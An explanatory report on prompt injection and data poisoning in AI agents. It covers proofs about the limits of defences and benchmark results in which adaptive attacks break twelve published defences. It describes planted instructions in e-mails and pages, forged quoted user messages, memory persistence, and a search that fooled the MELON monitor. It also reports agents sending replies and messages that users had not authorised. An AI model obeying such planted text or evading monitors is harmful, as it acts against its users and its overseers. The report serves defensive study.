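# Can AI systems be secured against cyberattack? Prompt injection, data poisoning and trust in what AI passes on

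## How AI systems read outside text, and how that text can be turned against them

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on such models, and developers now connect them to mailboxes, document stores, web browsers and payment systems. A model with these connections reads a lot of text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, and some of it may come from an attacker.

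Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's aim instead of its user's or developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, an e-mail or a shared file rather than typing it into the system, and the model reads it while doing other work. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material in what a system learns from, searches or remembers.

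Sources use these terms differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, limits data poisoning to training data and classifies tampering with web pages and documents as indirect prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found more than twenty public collections of attacks with incompatible vocabularies in *SoK*, a survey of attack techniques. The wider sense of poisoning, which includes tampering with what a system reads after training, suits systems with search and memory because a false page can mislead them without any retraining.

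A clerk at a small manufacturing firm might ask an AI office assistant to read the latest e-mail from a parts supplier, look the supplier up on the web, write a summary and draft the payment. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that can act through tools. Its tools are a mailbox, a search engine and the firm's payment system.

### One sequence of tokens

Software around the model joins the clerk's request, the e-mail and the web page into one text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the clerk's request.

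Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe what happens next as a loop. The agent receives the two prompts and may fetch passages from a document store and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its input values. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats. In the clerk's case, the first pass opens the mailbox and adds the supplier's e-mail, and the second runs a search and adds a web page. By the time the model drafts the payment, it is continuing a text with at least four authors: the developer, the clerk, the supplier and whoever wrote the page.

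Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input to show which role each part belongs to, such as system, user or tool. These markers are arbitrary. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families use quite different special tokens for the same role, because each family's training format sets its own. Training teaches the model to give more weight to text under some markers than others. OpenAI has written down such a ranking, called the Chain of Command, which it explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Every instruction has an authority level, which determines which instruction the model should prefer when they conflict.

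Whether a model follows a ranking of this kind depends on what it learned, because a role marker is only more text in the sequence. An operating system, by contrast, refuses a user who lacks the right permission, however that user words the request.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely models follow the role markers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on that activity. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the models had gone by the markers alone, the classifier would have rated these messages as tool output with near certainty. Across four models, it instead rated them as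 user text with 76% to 88% probability and as tool output with at most 20%, because the writing style outweighed the label.

The same confusion predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a planted order to upload a private file. They kept the order's wording the same and varied the text around it, sometimes adding only a statement that the user had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the order succeeded 2% of the time in the group that the classifier rated least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group it rated most like user text. The classifier work covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the largest commercial models work the same way internally.

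Even with better markers, an assistant couldn't tell from a sentence alone whether it is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that asks its reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat that line as content to report, but if the user has asked it to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. The supplier's e-mail also properly contains a request for money, a due date and an account number, and the clerk wants the assistant to act on them. An assistant that ignored everything in outside text that looked like an instruction would be safe from much prompt injection but useless for paying bills. Wang and colleagues found that existing tests mostly leave out tasks in which the agent must rely on what it reads along the way, and that this omission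 makes defences that shut out outside text look better than they are.

### Points of entry

Training data is the earliest place an attacker can plant text. Developers collect too much of it from the web to read it all. NIST notes, for example, that some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys domains on that list can replace what the addresses serve. After training, the planted text is no longer visible, and only its effect on the model remains. One possible effect is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present.

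The other entry points matter after training, when the model is in use. Many systems use retrieval, which means they search a document store or the web and give the results to the model before it answers. A firm's store may hold contracts, manuals and supplier records, and anyone who can add or edit a file there can insert text that the assistant may read. Wang and colleagues class such stores, along with training data, as partly trusted, because most researchers assume they are clean and a minority study what happens when they are not.

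Almost anyone can put text on the live web or in someone's mailbox. An attacker can publish a page and use search-engine tricks to raise its ranking, or send an e-mail. The text can also be hidden from people. For example, a comment in a page's code doesn't appear on the screen, but an assistant that reads the code receives it.

If planted text in an e-mail gets an assistant to save a rule to its memory, such as copying every future invoice to an outside address, deleting the e-mail does not remove the rule. Chang and colleagues point out that the model may later receive the saved rule as trusted guidance, although it came from an untrusted source. The same applies to skills, which are files of instructions that users install to teach an agent a task.

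Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked source of outside text. An agent relies on ordinary-language descriptions of its tools, placed in or near the system prompt. A firm that installs an outside vendor's payment tool therefore lets the vendor add text to the same part of the model's input as the developer's own instructions.

Labelling each source as trusted or untrusted helps only as far as the labels are right. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a company treats external mail as untrusted and internal mail as trusted, and an attacker inside the organisation sends the same planted instruction by internal mail.

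### Wrong actions and false content

Suppose the supplier's e-mail contains planted text that makes the assistant forward the firm's other invoices to a stranger. The assistant has then gone beyond the clerk's request, which was for a summary and one payment. Now suppose instead that the e-mail is harmless, but the web search turns up a forged page that lists the attacker's bank account as the supplier's. The assistant writes the summary and drafts a payment for the correct amount, as the clerk asked, but it passes on the false account details in the draft.

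Chang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between attacks that change which actions an agent takes and attacks that change only the content of its actions or answers. Their examples also involve a user who wants an invoice summarised. Planted text can add an action by making the agent pay the invoice. It can also corrupt the answer without changing the sequence of actions, by making the agent report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500.

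Forwarding invoices adds an extra step to the assistant's log, and a rule that forbids mail to unknown addresses would stop it. The misdirected payment, however, leaves a log with exactly the expected steps in the expected order. Catching it requires getting the right account number from somewhere other than the page that supplied the wrong one.

False content can mislead a model without including an instruction. The order to report $50 is prompt injection because it is an instruction to the model. The forged page only gives an account number, as a genuine page would, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch it.

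Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models handle wrong answers from outside sources. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, they posed a problem and supplied an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator that gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct result is 127). They measured separately whether a model could tell that the answer was wrong and whether it used the answer anyway. On a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still used it 93% to 100% of the time.

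They describe the pull of a supplied answer with a simple relation. Let *q* be the probability the model gives an answer before the outside evidence arrives and *p* the probability afterwards. For a supplied answer *v* and any rival *y*,

log [*p*(*v*) / *p*(*y*)] = *w* · log [*q*(*v*) / *q*(*y*)] + *φ*

where *φ* is the push from the evidence and *w* is the weight that the model's earlier view keeps. A reasoner who followed the rules of probability would have *w* = 1. In the arithmetic tests the measured values ran from 0.20 to 0.65, so a model that started out favouring the right answer lost much of that advantage as soon as a tool offered a different one. The most persuasive errors were those the model was already inclined to make.

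These were reasoning problems, and the models could have worked out or checked many of the answers themselves. A supplier's bank account number is a harder case in one respect, because the model can't calculate it and, unless it has seen the number before, has no strong earlier belief to weigh against the one on the page.

### From SQL injection to indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older flaw in programs that query databases using the language SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then end the intended query and start another, perhaps one that deletes the table. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

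Several people noticed in 2022 that language models had a similar weakness. Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user used the phrase "prompt injection" when asking whether services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, allowed an equivalent of SQL injection. The term spread in September. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, instead followed instructions inside the passage, even when the prompt warned that it might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name for the whole class of attack and hoped it could be fixed in the same way as SQL injection, by putting instructions and data in separate parameters. Readers soon pointed to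 an OpenAI model that already took the two separately and still followed commands in the data. Four days after the first post, Willison conceded in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had a reliable fix for SQL injection but none for prompt injection.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has since criticised the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine processes commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no such difference to enforce, and the flaw may never be fully fixed. David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting on their behalf. The office assistant fits that description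 well because it has access to the payment system.

In all the early examples, somebody typed the hostile text into the system or into a message that a bot would answer. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the indirect form, in which the text is planted in material the system reads. They built test applications on GPT-4 with search, e-mail, an address book and a simple memory, and they also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat by placing text in the code of pages it was reading. In one demonstration, text planted in an e-mail made the assistant forward that text to everyone in the address book, which is how a computer worm spreads. In another, planted text made the assistant save it to memory, and after a restart it took effect again when the user asked the assistant to recall the last conversation. Bing Chat ended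 a session when a user typed certain prompts but followed the same prompts when they arrived through a web page.

Greshake and colleagues also distinguished malicious side tasks from manipulation of the main task, such as false summaries or the suppression of particular sources. Both harms in the clerk's case had therefore been described by early 2023. Their test applications used prepared content, and their attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective in larger projects. The work showed that these attacks were possible but did not establish how often they would succeed.

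### How researchers measure attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal in a test. If 100 planted e-mails lead an assistant to leak a file seven times, the rate is 7%. A low rate can still mean a high risk, because sending many e-mails costs almost nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure can have a better chance than this formula gives.

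That possibility is the reason to distinguish tests that use static attacks from tests that use adaptive ones. A static attack is fixed in advance, typically as an entry in a published list, while an adaptive attack is one the attacker designs or adjusts to beat the particular defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined several defences, including two that change the prompt. One marks off parts of the text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. Against these two, a benchmark's static attacks had success rates as low as 1%. Nasr and colleagues then ran an automated search that tried many candidate texts, scored the results and had a language model revise the best ones. This raised the success rate above 95% against both defences.

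A success rate also covers only the attacks that were tested. Chang and colleagues sorted nine widely used benchmarks by nine properties of an attack and found that most of the attacks were visible, in plain language, contained in a single piece of text and without lasting effect on the agent. Even across all nine benchmarks, 13% of the possible pairings of properties had no test. False content is also harder to score than a wrong action. A tester can check whether an agent sent out a file, but has to know what a true summary would have said to count a false one as a successful attack.

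The search that broke those two defences used a language model to write its attacks, and defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses first. Can defences keep pace with attackers who also use AI? And when the assistant's summary confidently gives the clerk an account number, how far can anyone trust information that has passed through an AI system?

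## Proofs about what cannot be guaranteed

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully fixed and advised security teams to treat it as a residual risk, meaning one that remains after they have applied every protection. David C added that an organisation that can't tolerate that risk may have picked the wrong job for a language model. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in the company's web browser, compared prompt injection to online scams and described it as unlikely ever to be fully solved, though OpenAI expected to keep reducing the risk.

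These were expert judgements, but in 2026 three groups of researchers published proofs that reach similar conclusions. One proof is about filters placed in front of a model, another about the model's internal workings, and the third about any system that must act on claims it can't check. Each proof applies only to defences that meet its assumptions.

### Filters in front of the model

Some defences are wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. An ideal wrapper would leave harmless prompts alone and make every harmful one harmless. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that no wrapper can do both under certain conditions.

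They give each prompt *x* a score *f*(*x*) for how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold *τ* and unsafe if its score is above it. The wrapper *D* turns *x* into *D*(*x*), and it is complete if *f*(*D*(*x*)) is below *τ* for every prompt. The proof needs three conditions:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts have similar scores, and the wrapper rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
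- **Utility preservation:** the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x*.
- **Connectedness:** the space of prompts is all in one piece, with both safe and unsafe prompts in it.

A simple case shows why a complete wrapper is then impossible. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own score, and set *τ* at 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged because they are safe. It must also leave 0.5 unchanged, since moving it would create a jump and break continuity. The prompt at 0.5 therefore reaches the model with its score still at the threshold. Connectedness ensures that the general case also has an edge like this, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it.

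Dropping any one condition makes a complete wrapper possible. In the same example, a wrapper that sends every number of 0.5 or more to 0 is complete but not continuous. Replacing every prompt with a single safe one would be continuous and complete but useless.

A prompt *z* that scores exactly *τ* may do no harm, so Bhatt and colleagues also looked at its neighbours. Let *K* be the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and *ℓ* the fastest rate at which the score changes along the wrapper's moves. The wrapper leaves *z* unchanged, so it can move a prompt at distance *d* from *z* by at most (*K* + 1)*d* and lower its score by at most *ℓ*(*K* + 1)*d*. If the score rises away from *z* faster than *ℓ*(*K* + 1) per unit of distance, some prompts remain unsafe. For a small model, Llama-3-8B, and a hypothetical wrapper, they roughly estimated that the score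 rises at a rate of 5, with *ℓ* and *K* both about 1. A prompt at distance 0.1 would then start 0.5 above the threshold, and the wrapper could lower its score by at most 0.2, so it would remain unsafe.

Bhatt and colleagues verified the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The conclusions therefore follow from the conditions, but the conditions fit real text poorly because prompts are strings of tokens, with nothing halfway between one string and the next. The researchers reply that a continuous surface can always be drawn through a finite set of observed prompts and scores. However, the troublesome point on that surface may lie between real prompts and so match no text anyone could send.

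They also proved a version for finite sets of prompts, where a complete defence is possible. The wrapper only has to sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, as a filter does when it replaces an attack with a harmless prompt.

Many practical filters are not continuous either. A blocklist stops a prompt that contains a banned phrase and passes one that differs by a letter. Bhatt and colleagues tested several discontinuous wrappers on a map of prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had sorted by how indirectly each prompt asked for unsafe content and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 filled cells on the map, 66 were unsafe. A wrapper that could move a prompt by one cell left 55 unsafe, and one that could move it by eight cells left none. These wrappers were given the scores, which a defender facing new text would not have, and the prompts were direct requests rather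 than text planted in an e-mail. Still, the result shows how narrow the theorem is. The theorem also leaves out training, changes to the model's design, checks on its output and human review.

### Telling trusted text from untrusted text

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) studied the model itself. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called the token's representation, and then works on those numbers. Trusted instructions and outside text go through the same conversion. If the model has no separate record of provenance (where a piece of information came from and what was done to it), it has to infer the text's source from the representations.

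How well anyone could do this depends on how much the two kinds of text overlap. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability that trusted text produces the representation *z*, and *Q*(*z*) the probability that untrusted text does. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

where the sum runs over all representations. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When half of all passages are trusted and half are not, which statisticians call equal priors, the lowest possible error rate is

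error = (1 − TV) / 2

This is a standard result in statistics, and no classifier can beat it using the representations alone.

Suppose that only three representations, A, B and C, are possible, with these made-up probabilities:

| Representation | Trusted text | Ordinary outside text | Attacker imitating trusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 20% |

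For ordinary outside text, TV is ½ × (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the lowest possible error is 25%. The best strategy is to call A trusted and C untrusted, and toss a coin for B. An attacker who copies the developer's phrasing and layout produces A more often and C less often. This shrinks the differences between the columns, and TV falls to ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. Even the best classifier is then wrong 45% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

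The attacker can do this because they choose the untrusted text. Ye and colleagues' experiment with planted orders fits the pattern, since the orders succeeded far more often when the surrounding text read like a user's. Pant and colleagues expect TV to keep falling as an attacker puts in more effort, but they did not prove this.

The error rate in the formula is also different from an attack success rate. If nine passages in ten came from outside, a classifier that called everything untrusted would be wrong only 10% of the time, but the assistant relying on it would ignore the clerk. A model may also mistake the source of a passage without following the instructions in it.

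For single tokens, overlap is certain, because the word "send" starts with the same representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in collections of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages, depending on the model family. Deeper in the model, the surrounding text changes each representation, and there the proof assumes some overlap. To support this assumption, they compared system prompts with user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, using another measure of distance, maximum mean discrepancy. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. This suggests that the model partly separates the two kinds of text and then loses some of the separation, but the measure does not convert into TV, so the formula still lacks a value for any real model.

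Their main theorem is about a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if outside texts with the same meaning always lead it to the same decisions about refusing requests, using tools and saving to memory. For instance, rewriting a request in another encoding should not turn a refusal into compliance. Developers can train a model on only a finite number of the practically endless ways to word a request, so good behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

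This result limits what training can certify, but it doesn't identify any wording that makes a particular model fail. When Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of attack on two small models, both models refused the harmful request every time, although the injected text changed the length and phrasing of their answers. Semantic-faithful control is also a weaker requirement than security, because an assistant that obeyed every planted order, regardless of phrasing, would fully meet it.

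The proof does not cover a system that keeps trusted and untrusted text apart by design. Pant and colleagues give several examples, including separate encoders for the two kinds of text, a tag on each token that records its source and that no text can alter, and a policy program outside the model that decides which tool calls to run. If the clerk's payment system accepts only account numbers on the firm's own supplier list, it doesn't matter whether the model mistakes an e-mail for an instruction from the developer.

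### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, start from a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed it to explain why the same disclosure can be proper in one setting and improper in another: a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the idea from sharing information to taking actions. Five parameters describe a request, such as an e-mail that asks the clerk's assistant to pay an invoice into a new account:

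- The **sender** is the source of the request, here the supplier or someone posing as the supplier.
- The **receiver** gets the result, here the holder of the new account.
- The **subject** is the party whose data or interests are at stake, here the firm.
- The **information type** is the data or action requested, here a payment.
- The **transmission principle** is the condition that makes the request legitimate, such as approval by the finance manager.

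An attacker can supply a false value for any of these. Suppose the e-mail says that the finance manager has already approved the new account. The assistant should pay if that is true, but if it is false, paying would complete a fraud. Like the forged web page, the sentence contains no instruction for a defence to remove.

The proof compares two cases. In one, the manager really approved the change, and in the other, an attacker made the approval up. The assistant has the same information in both, including its memory, its tool results and the outcome of every check it was able to make, so it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate payment with probability 1 − *p*, and these two error probabilities always add up to 1. A fixed rule sets *p* at 0 or 1, so it is certain to be wrong in one of the two cases.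 Randomising only divides the error between them, so an assistant that paid 20% of the time would carry out 20% of such attacks and block 80% of such legitimate requests.

This argument doesn't depend on how language models work, since a human clerk with the same e-mail and no telephone would face the same choice. It is the most general of the three proofs, but it applies only where such a pair of states exists. Someone who could call the finance manager, for example, could tell the two states apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not shown that such a pair exists in every deployment. They also argue, more broadly but informally, that attackers can invent an endless variety of contexts while each check covers only some of them, so highly autonomous agents will meet more and more cases they can't resolve.

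They generated 4,200 pairs of business e-mails that were identical except for one clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, and the other contained a neutral request or remark, for example that an automated reply would be fine. They then tested whether two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart. The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen e-mail with a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The detectors were given only the e-mail, without the user's request that would have shown the claim to be false, and the e-mails contained none of the typical attack phrases that such detectors are trained to find. This kind of attack therefore gets past these two detectors, but a detector with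 more context might catch it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the e-mails to two models that could send replies: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign 70B, a version of the Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection. In some runs the user had asked only for a summary, so the models should have sent no replies. In others the user had authorised replies.

| Share of cases in which the model sent a reply | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
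|---|---|---|
| Summary only, neutral e-mail | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only, false claim of authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorised, neutral e-mail | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorised, false claim of authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse than Llama. The false claim raised the failure rate by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. In most failures, the model replied to a harmless e-mail without permission. The system prompt probably encouraged this by telling the assistant to send mail whenever appropriate and not to ask the user first. Asking would have been the simplest way for the assistant to find out which situation it was in.

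The same kind of static e-mail worked only 0.67% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised any sending. In the adaptive attack, a second copy of the model wrote e-mails, received feedback on each failure and tried again, with three runs per scenario and up to 15 rounds per run. The first e-mail of a run was enough in 61.4% of cases. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread, where the assistant treated it as the user's own words. The best of these e-mails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

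These numbers show how easily an attacker can exploit unverified claims, but many of the failures were avoidable. An assistant with access to the user's sent mail could search for the quoted message and find that it doesn't exist.

Another experiment shows that a little extra information can help a lot. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's e-mail combined a task the user had authorised with a request to message an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

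### Does security need a guarantee?

None of the three proofs gives a failure rate. A defence that fails once in a billion attempts and one that fails half the time both lack a perfect guarantee. Whether a system is secure enough depends on how often attacks succeed, how many attempts an attacker can make and how much damage one success can do.

The first of these can become very small. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on only 0.05% of the direct prompt injections written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure measures resistance to a familiar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted higher failure rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach the clerk's assistant.

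Even if only 0.05% of attacks succeed, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts can expect about five successes. If the assistant can pay any sum to any account, five successes could ruin the firm. If the payment system blocks payments over $500 to unapproved accounts, and the assistant can't change that limit, the same five successes cost at most $2,500. The model is just as easy to fool, but many firms could accept that risk.

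OpenAI had moved towards this view by March. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that spotting a well-made attack is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends designing systems so that an attack does limited damage even when it works, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can issue. OpenAI's standing advice page, *Understanding prompt injections*, still warns users that following its advice may not prevent every attack.

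British officials have also kept to their position. The NCSC co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from the language models inside them. The NCSC stated in other guidance, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that an agent is not ready for use if its owners can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. In more detailed interim advice in August 2026, the agency told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model and to give each agent only the access its task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

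Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an earlier flaw in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as if it were program code. Engineers needed about three decades to bring buffer overflows under control, using several partial protections and safer programming languages. David C warns that SQL injection caused a decade of breaches before better practices spread, and that prompt injection could do the same if companies build AI into most of their applications before they adopt better practices.

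For some tasks, the lack of a guarantee is reason enough not to rely on a language model. A firm that could not survive a single fraudulent transfer should not let a model give final approval to large payments, however low the model's measured failure rate. The firm could still use the model to prepare the payments if something outside the model decides whether to approve them.

Two of the proofs don't apply to controls of that kind. A program that labels each piece of data with its source, and checks the labels before a payment goes out, is not a continuous rewriting of prompts, and it doesn't have to guess the source from the model's representations. The argument from two indistinguishable states still applies, because the labels are part of the information available to the system. Suppose the software correctly labels an account number as coming from the web and blocks the payment. This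 prevents fraud if the number came from the forged page, but it also blocks a legitimate payment if the supplier has changed banks and posted the new number on its site. The label is the same in both cases, so someone has to call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had to tell them apart.

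## Experiments on defences inside the model

How often a planted instruction works depends on the model and on how its developers have protected it. Many defences are designed to make the model ignore planted text, or to catch the text before the model acts on it, without changing the assistant's tools or permissions.

### How the defences work

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. Both are very easy to add, but the model can still follow injected instructions.

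An instruction hierarchy, such as OpenAI's Chain of Command, ranks the sources of a model's input. Tool output, which includes the supplier's e-mail, ranks lowest. Developers train the model on conflicts between the levels. In one OpenAI exercise, a high-ranking message orders the model never to reveal a PIN, an attacker writes a lower-ranking message, and a program checks whether the model obeyed the order.

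A detection classifier is a separate and usually much smaller model that scores how closely each piece of outside text resembles an attack. Its developers train it on harmless text mixed with known attacks, and the surrounding software blocks or removes anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail, such as a supplier's polite request to pay by Friday, which looks a little like an injection.

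SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers. Each training example contains a user's request, some outside text with a planted instruction, a good answer *g* that does what the user asked and a bad answer *b* that follows the planted instruction. A standard method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log *σ*( *β* [ log (*π*(*g*) / *π*₀(*g*)) − log (*π*(*b*) / *π*₀(*b*)) ] )

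Here *π* is the model's current probability of giving an answer, *π*₀ is that probability before training, *β* controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 once training has doubled the probability of the good answer and halved that of the bad one.

The formula does not represent where an instruction came from, so the model has to learn this from the examples. He, Wang and colleagues point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) that developers of such defences build their examples from a handful of handwritten templates. SecAlign 70B, which sent many unauthorised replies in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's e-mail tests, was trained this way.

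### AgentDojo

Many researchers test these defences in AgentDojo, a simulated environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Its four suites of tasks cover banking, travel, the chat program Slack and a general office workspace. The agent works as it normally would, and its tool calls change a simulated account or mailbox. To stage an attack, the tester plants an instruction in something the agent has to read, such as a transaction record. Afterwards, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it completed the attacker's.

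These checks produce the attack success rate and two other scores. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one. All three are necessary because an agent that refused all work would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%. An agent can also complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one run, for example by paying the right bill and then sending money to the attacker.

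AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of handwritten attacks, so a developer who uses it as supplied is running a static test.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the twelve had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own evaluations. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the later version of SecAlign, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

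| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the input | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
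| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on pairs of answers | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detection classifier | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Detection classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detection classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

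RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants an answer the developer has forbidden. The other ten target prompt injection.

All the attacks repeated a cycle of proposing, scoring and revising texts. Against RPO, Nasr and colleagues used a gradient method, which uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to swap. Against several other defences, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, giving it five rounds to improve each text and updating its weights according to the scores. In the automated search that broke Spotlighting and the other AgentDojo defences, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight candidate texts at a time and another model rated the results from 1 to 10.

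The attack on MELON shows what adapting to a defence involves. MELON runs the agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by an order to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from planted text, because a summary wouldn't need it. The search by Nasr and colleagues had already succeeded 76% of the time without a description of this design. When they supplied one, the search soon found texts that told the model to drop the malicious order if it was only writing a summary, so the malicious tool call didn't appear in the second run.

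Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a shared set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Yet most individual submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, according to the paper's appendix. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with Prompt Guard. This is weak evidence that Prompt Guard did any harm, because contestants varied greatly in skill and each comparison used a single task. The contest is better evidence that a defence can stop the great majority of attempts and still fail when many people attack it.

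The conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, saw its confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

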